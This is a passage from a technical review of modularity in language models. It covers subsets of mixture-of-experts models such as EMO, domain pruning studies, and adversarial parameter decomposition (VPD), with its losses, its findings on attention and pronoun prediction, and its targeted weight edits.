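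| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

EMO is a weak model by current standards, so a loss of a few points can be a larger share of its margin above guessing than it looks. With all its experts, it scores 17.8 points above guessing on MMLU. It loses 8% of that margin with 32 experts and 16% with 16 experts. The 16% loss is still small for a model without seven-eighths of its experts.

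The ordinary model's failure shows that running a few experts per token is not enough to produce groups that work alone. Balancing over many documents does not seem to be enough either. Wang, Bhagia and Min list balancing over small shares among the outdated features of an earlier model, which suggests that their ordinary model also balanced over many documents. The architecture does allow such groups, as EMO's success shows. The last column of the table suggests that developers could add some of this modularity late, in less than 5% of the training.

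Even in EMO, a subset of experts still needs all the attention layers and the expert that always runs, so it is not a complete model. One set of experts may also be able to answer exam questions on any subject. In the committee study, ordinary models used nearly the same experts for different exam subjects. Giving law questions to the physics experts would have tested this possibility, but Wang, Bhagia and Min do not report such a test.

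One result counts against the idea that a single set of experts serves all exams. MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have a category called "other" for miscellaneous subjects, which the team left out of its averages. In the models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than smaller models trained from scratch, although they did as well or better on the rest of the exams. If the same experts could answer every exam question, the subsets should have at least matched the smaller models on this category too.

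The team also trained a 32-expert subset further on its own, then put it back into the full model in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the subset did by itself.

### From grammatical to topical groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI model then named the clusters. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. *EMO* (2026), a blog post by Ai2, the research institute that released the model, gives the example of an article on health. Nearly all of the article's tokens fall into EMO's health cluster, while the ordinary model's largest cluster for it consists of words like "the" and "your".

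Part of this difference follows from the training method, which makes the tokens of a document share experts. But different articles on health also use the same pool, though the method does not require this. Across 20 million web documents covering 24 human-labelled domains, most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity in expert use above 0.6 in the ordinary model. In EMO, similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related domains were more alike than unrelated ones.

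One of EMO's clusters contains the first token of every document, regardless of topic. The model has to process this token without any context. From the second token on, the model settles into a pattern of expert use for most documents, and this pattern often lasts to the end of the document.

### Subsets of ordinary models

Some ordinary models tolerate the loss of many experts better than the one in the EMO study. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. They chose which experts to keep for each domain, using 25 examples. With half of its experts, the model averaged 66.55 on eight tests, compared with 67.20 for the full model. With a quarter, it averaged 45.22. DeepSeek-V3's score fell less with a quarter of its experts, from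 54.08 to 49.19.

These results depended heavily on how the team chose the experts. Its method, EASY-EP, multiplies an expert's routing weight by the size of its output, and gives more importance to tokens that the layer changes a lot. When the team ranked experts by routing weight alone, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 8.75 with a quarter of its experts. Poor selection could make a model look less modular than it is. However, Wang, Bhagia and Min tried EASY-EP on their ordinary model, and the model's performance still fell sharply as they removed more experts.

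A model can also translate with only some of its experts. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) removed half of the experts in gpt-oss-20b, and translation quality fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 69% removed, it fell to 0.859. The remaining experts also worked for three languages that the team had not used to choose them. The team tested no other tasks, so the results do not show whether these experts are specific to translation.

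*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* suggests why discarding whole experts can do so much damage. In six ordinary models, it identified neurons that were among the most important for only one domain. Between 66% and 83% of them were in experts where that domain was over-represented. The rest were in other experts, so discarding those experts also removes neurons that the domain uses. In one model, the average score on eleven tasks was 2.91 points higher after removing a quarter of the neurons, chosen across all the experts, than after removing whole experts.

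### Removing one group and keeping the rest

The opposite experiment is to remove a group of experts and keep everything else, which tests whether the group is necessary for its subject. Dong and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1. They listed the 128 most used experts per layer for mathematics, code and science, then for each subject removed the experts that were only on that subject's list. Removing a subject's experts lowered its scores by 9.75 points for mathematics, 7.64 for code and 11.82 for science, while scores in the other subjects changed by at most 2.25 points in either direction. They did not report the effect of removing random experts, but random removals would be unlikely to lower scores most in the matching subject all three times.

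This is better evidence for subject modules in an ordinary model than any of the routing studies provide. The result may reflect how the developers balanced the experts. Qiu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, balanced expert use over the whole training batch.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found less modularity in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They chose 16 of its 128 experts for each of six functions and tested whether removing them did at most a third as much damage elsewhere as it did to that function. Only the Arabic experts clearly passed. Removing them raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on English, the next most affected language, by 0.43. The groups for Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general knowledge failed the strictest version of the test,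 though code and mathematics came close. Removing the code experts raised the loss on code by 0.49 nats and on mathematics by 0.17.

The method may have hidden some modules. Salomone and colleagues seem to have removed the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. The numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. Many of the experts they removed may therefore have had little to do with the function they were testing.

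Wang, Bhagia and Min did not run this kind of test on EMO. They suggest that developers could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content in an application for children, or restrict access to the experts associated with biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. This would work only if the other experts had not learned the same material, and EMO's training does not prevent them from learning it.

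## Splitting a small model's weights into pieces used on few inputs

Parameter decomposition looks for modules in a model after ordinary training. It searches for a way to split the model's weights into new pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a whole, very small language model. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at a typical token. These numbers are weak evidence of modules, because the method rewards sparse use. Better evidence comes from testing whether the pieces reproduce the model's behaviour and whether editing a piece has the expected effect, but the results of these tests are mixed.

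### Looking for units in the weights

A model's designers choose how to divide it into neurons, attention heads and experts, but training does not specifically push each of these components to have exactly one function. A neuron can take part in several functions through superposition, and a typical expert seems to have several unrelated specialities. An attention layer can also split one computation across several heads.

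Sparse autoencoders partly solve this by looking for combinations of activations. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that activations, as the results of a computation, reveal little about the mechanisms that produced them. It proposes looking for units in the parameters instead, which are what training changes.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The method splits a network's parameters into simple components that add up to the originals, and tries to use as few components as possible on each input. Apollo Research, where the researchers worked at the time, reports that it recovered known mechanisms from toy networks, including features in superposition. But each component was a full set of parameters, so 1,000 components took as much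 memory as 1,000 copies of the network.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, reduced the computation required by splitting each weight matrix into much simpler pieces. It removed pieces at random to learn which ones the network needed. Researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a whole language model. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging removals.

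### Splitting a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which the team calls a subcomponent, and Δ is a small remainder. For an input x, the subcomponent outputs (V_c · x) U_c, so it responds to one direction, V_c, and adds a multiple of another, U_c.

The matrix diag(2, 1), with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), doubles the first entry of its input and leaves the second unchanged. We can split it into two subcomponents, one with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 0), the first subcomponent gives (2, 0) and the second gives (0, 0). The matrix therefore uses only the first subcomponent on this input, and we could remove the second without changing the output.

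The same matrix is also the sum of a subcomponent with rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) and one with rows (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 0), these output (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), so both are necessary. But if the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), this second split would need only one subcomponent per input, while the first would need both. The right split therefore depends on which inputs the model receives as well as on its weights.

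VPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. This lets it separate mechanisms in superposition, such as those for three colours that share two neurons.

### Causal importance

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. Removing the weights that encode this fact should not change the model's output on a prompt that does not involve it.

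VPD expresses this idea as a number, the subcomponent's causal importance, which it estimates separately at every token position. If the importance is 0, fully or partly removing the subcomponent at that position should not change the model's output. If it is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts these values from the model's activations. This network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, nearly 20 times as many as the weights it helps to explain.

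During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is its causal importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.6 can have any strength from 0.6 to 1. The output should stay the same for every combination of values of r, so the unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination.

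Removing all the unneeded subcomponents together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so that test would let us call both unneeded. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

The weaker test would also accept a decomposition unrelated to how the model works. For each text in a collection, we could invent a component whose weights give the right output on that text, and call it unneeded on all the others. One last component would make the sum of all the components equal the original weights. Each text would then need only one component, which is as sparse as possible, but the decomposition would be a lookup table. VPD's rule excludes it because adding back some of the supposedly unneeded components would ruin the output.

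The rule also handles parts that can replace each other. In the earlier example of min(1, a + b) with both inputs at 1, at least one input must count as important because removing both changes the output, but the rule does not determine which one.

### The five training losses

VPD adds up five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when a search chooses the most damaging values of r |
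| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the values of r are random |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | A large Δ |

The importance loss sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and averages the total over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so the loss increasingly pushes small values all the way to zero.

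This loss does not stop one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. If it is important on 50 tokens for one job and on 50 others for the second, splitting it in two leaves the total at 100. The frequency loss for a subcomponent is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s), where s = Σ gᵖ over all tokens

If importances are 0 or 1, s is the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is important. The penalty is 100 × log₂(101), or about 666, for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 50 × log₂(51), or about 567, for the two separate ones together, so splitting lowers the penalty.

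VPD's main addition is the adversarial loss. VPD adjusts the values of r, using gradients, to change the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition so that the output changes little under those values. Random removals rarely include the worst combinations, and when the decomposition was trained without this loss, a search could find removals that made the output worse than random.

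An unlimited search would be too strict a test. In superposition, many unneeded subcomponents may each add a little noise. If 1,000 of them add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3 in size. A search that removed all the negative ones could raise it to about 5. To prevent this, Bushnaq's team tested the decomposition using the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so the search could not adapt to the noise in any one text.

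### What the decomposition found

The team applied VPD to a four-block transformer that they had trained on part of the Pile. The model has 67 million parameters, of which 28 million are in the 24 matrices they decomposed. The rest convert tokens into vectors and hidden states into token scores. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, but the average importance of most of them fell to nearly zero.

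| Block | Subcomponents in use | Average number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The 205 subcomponents are 2.1% of those in use, or an average of between eight and nine per matrix. For comparison, describing one of these matrices exactly could require up to 768 rank-one pieces.

Subcomponents also tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. The team asked a language model to pick the odd one out from several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not. When the team excluded importances below 0.1, the model did about as well with subcomponents as with features from the usual form of the transcoders described below.

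### Attention across several heads

VPD splits each attention matrix as a whole, without first dividing it into heads. If x and y are the normalised hidden states of the current token and an earlier one, the score in one head is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

score = Σ (V_q · x) × (U_q · U_k) × (V_k · y)

Here, U_q and U_k are the parts of the subcomponents' outputs that belong to that head. The full formula also includes the distance between the tokens. A pair contributes only if its query subcomponent responds to the current token and its key subcomponent responds to the earlier one.

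In the second block, one such pair directs attention to recent tokens. The model needs its query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads where that attention had been strong, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on it. This is good evidence that several heads share one mechanism. It is stronger evidence than the subcomponent having weights in several heads, which VPD allows by default.

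The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. The model needs this key subcomponent on only 16% of tokens. Together, the query and key subcomponents direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually important when the verb comes after "it" or "there", but not after "she" or "they", because it affects attention only if a matching key subcomponent has responded to an earlier word. A subcomponent can therefore respond strongly to a token without affecting the output.

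### How the model predicts "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq's team trained a new set of importances for this prediction alone, again with adversarial removals, to find the subcomponents behind it. This left 150 subcomponents.

Two pathways influenced the prediction most. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the fourth block. Removing its last subcomponent from the full model changed the top prediction to "his". The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

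When the team left out the random and adversarial removals, only six subcomponents remained, nearly all of them from these two pathways. With these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. They also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But an adversarial search that added back some of the other subcomponents lowered the probability to below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150.

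The six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce the word, but they do not fully explain how the model does it. The others matter partly because they suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks, which do not search for damaging combinations. It is also a reason to be cautious about the test in which Arora's team kept about 200 neurons and held the others at their averages.

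For "The prince lost his crown", the same procedure found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. The pathway for the verb was partly the same, but the pathway for female gender was missing. This reuse is some evidence that the subcomponents are not just artifacts of individual sentences.

### How faithful the decomposition is

If VPD has found the right subcomponents, the model should work almost as well with only those it labels as important. The table shows the loss on new text. The last column shows how much of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached that loss.

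| Weights | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the loss rises by 0.23 nats, so the probability of the right token is typically about 20% lower. The share of training compute recovered falls much more steeply because late training improves a model slowly. The needed subcomponents therefore reproduce most of what the model learned early in training but lose much of what it learned later. Other methods have this problem too. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4, although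 comparisons between such different models are rough.

VPD did less well in adversarial tests, which searched for damaging ways to remove subcomponents it had labelled as unneeded. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence below 11, so the two longest searches made the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

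Bushnaq's team do not want complete robustness, since the search could exploit noise even in a good decomposition. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the removals that people might want to make. But they expect much more robustness to be possible, and are unsure whether the current level is enough to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model.

### Comparison with transcoders

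A transcoder is a separate network that imitates a feed-forward layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing a single vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

The team replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders and measured the increase in loss. VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, whether the team counted features and subcomponents or the parameters in them. However, VPD had an advantage because the test measured the model's final predictions, which the team had trained VPD to reproduce, while they had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output.

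New transcoders were also trained on the final predictions. In some tests, each transcoder received the original model's hidden states ("clean inputs"), and in others it received hidden states that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
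| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer led overall in this comparison. Transcoders did better when the test matched their training but far worse when it did not, apparently because they had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating the layers accurately. VPD's stability therefore counts in its favour, though its training also exposes it to a much wider range of partial removals.

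When the team varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD from half to four times the original number, VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time, not counting those active less than once per million tokens. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available, partly because broad features split into narrower ones.

### Editing single pieces

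If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq's team tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They chose a subcomponent in the third block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction it responds to, V, and replaced the direction it adds, U:

W′ = W + (U_new − U) Vᵀ

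The new direction raises the score of the letter "o", so the edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces such as ":o". The edit required no further training.

For comparison, they used LoRA, a common method that trains small low-rank additions to a matrix, on the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the manual edit in the text around emoticons, but more in other text. With 947 examples, it caused less in both. The team acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them. The result shows that a precise edit is possible, but not that most functions are this easy to edit.

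*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later report from Goodfire, used the same decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. The first attempt adjusted the strengths of 16 subcomponents, most of which concerned foreign languages in general, and often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The second adjusted only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. As few as four German training tokens were then enough to reduce German predictions to chance, with less than 0.1 nats of damage to English, whereas LoRA needed 32 tokens.

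The single-subcomponent edit left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training had only protected English. It still damaged Italian, probably because the label was wrong and the subcomponent also responds to some Italian text. The comparison with LoRA is somewhat unfair, as the author points out, because the decomposition had already used a large amount of German text.

The edit is good evidence of selectivity, but not of necessity. The best version reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of setting it to zero, and the reversal may have sent the later layers a misleading signal. The damage could be much greater than removing the subcomponent would cause, as with the neurons that Ahmad's team pushed past their normal range. Ordinary neurons can also be selective for a language, so this experiment does not show that subcomponents are better units than neurons. A commenter asked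 whether sparse autoencoders would have worked as well, and the author replied that this would be hard to test.

### From sparse pieces to modules

Bushnaq's team assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Two of VPD's losses also reward sparse use, so the method is partly responsible for how few subcomponents are needed. A useful control would be to decompose a model with random or shuffled weights and check whether it needs more subcomponents to reach the same accuracy. The team did not report this control.

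The stable number of subcomponents in use is better evidence of real structure, because no loss sets it directly. But repeated runs do not find the same subcomponents. When Bushnaq's team matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions subcomponents add and 0.52 for the directions they respond to, compared with about 0.13 before training. Standard transcoders were more consistent, at 0.81 for those that replace one layer and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. The team suggests that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a subcomponent can usefully describe part of the model without being the only correct description.

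Some subcomponents seem necessary for a narrow function. On one short prompt containing an opening angle bracket, the model predicted a closing one with a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents together lowered this to 0.046, and much of the lost probability went to other closing marks, such as a round bracket. The model apparently still predicted that a bracket should close, but no longer reliably predicted which kind. The damage was selective in this respect, though the team did not report its effect on other abilities.

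A subcomponent is also too small to be a module for something like chemistry. It belongs to one weight matrix, while even predicting "her" involved 150 subcomponents. To find larger units, the team grouped subcomponents that are important at the same positions. Their method minimises

Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it, and α controls the cost of large groups. Merging two subcomponents that are always important together lowers this cost, because one group then replaces two. Merging two that are rarely important together raises it, unless α is very small, because the larger group counts as important whenever either of them is.

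The team rarely used these groups in their analysis and did not tune α carefully. The method also misses mechanisms whose parts work at different token positions, as those of attention mechanisms often do. VPD has identified small, selective parts of the model, but the team has not shown that these parts form larger groups that one could remove or run separately.

### Larger models and mechanisms in constant use

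Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), came closer to extracting a part that works alone. Their method decomposes only the mechanisms for a chosen kind of input and leaves everything else in one large component. From a four-block transformer, they extracted a submodel for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Extracting it took about 7% of the computation used for the published decomposition. In a 12-block model, they removed and altered memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. However, CSS and memorised sequences are both narrow targets.

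Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as more or less ready for larger models, but the computation it requires is a serious obstacle. The network that predicts causal importance has about eight times as many parameters as the original model and trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the original, so training it alone took roughly twice as much computation. The pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude reports in *SVD and VPD* that they stopped a VPD run after 11,800 of 50,000 planned steps because of the cost.

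A commenter on the announcement of VPD made the more basic objection that the method depends on mechanisms affecting only a few tokens, while the most important ones to understand, such as those behind deception, might be active on many. The team replied by pointing to the pair of subcomponents for recent tokens, which the model needs almost everywhere. VPD can therefore find a mechanism in constant use, but the team conceded that it would have trouble separating several in the same layer, since no input would use one without the others.
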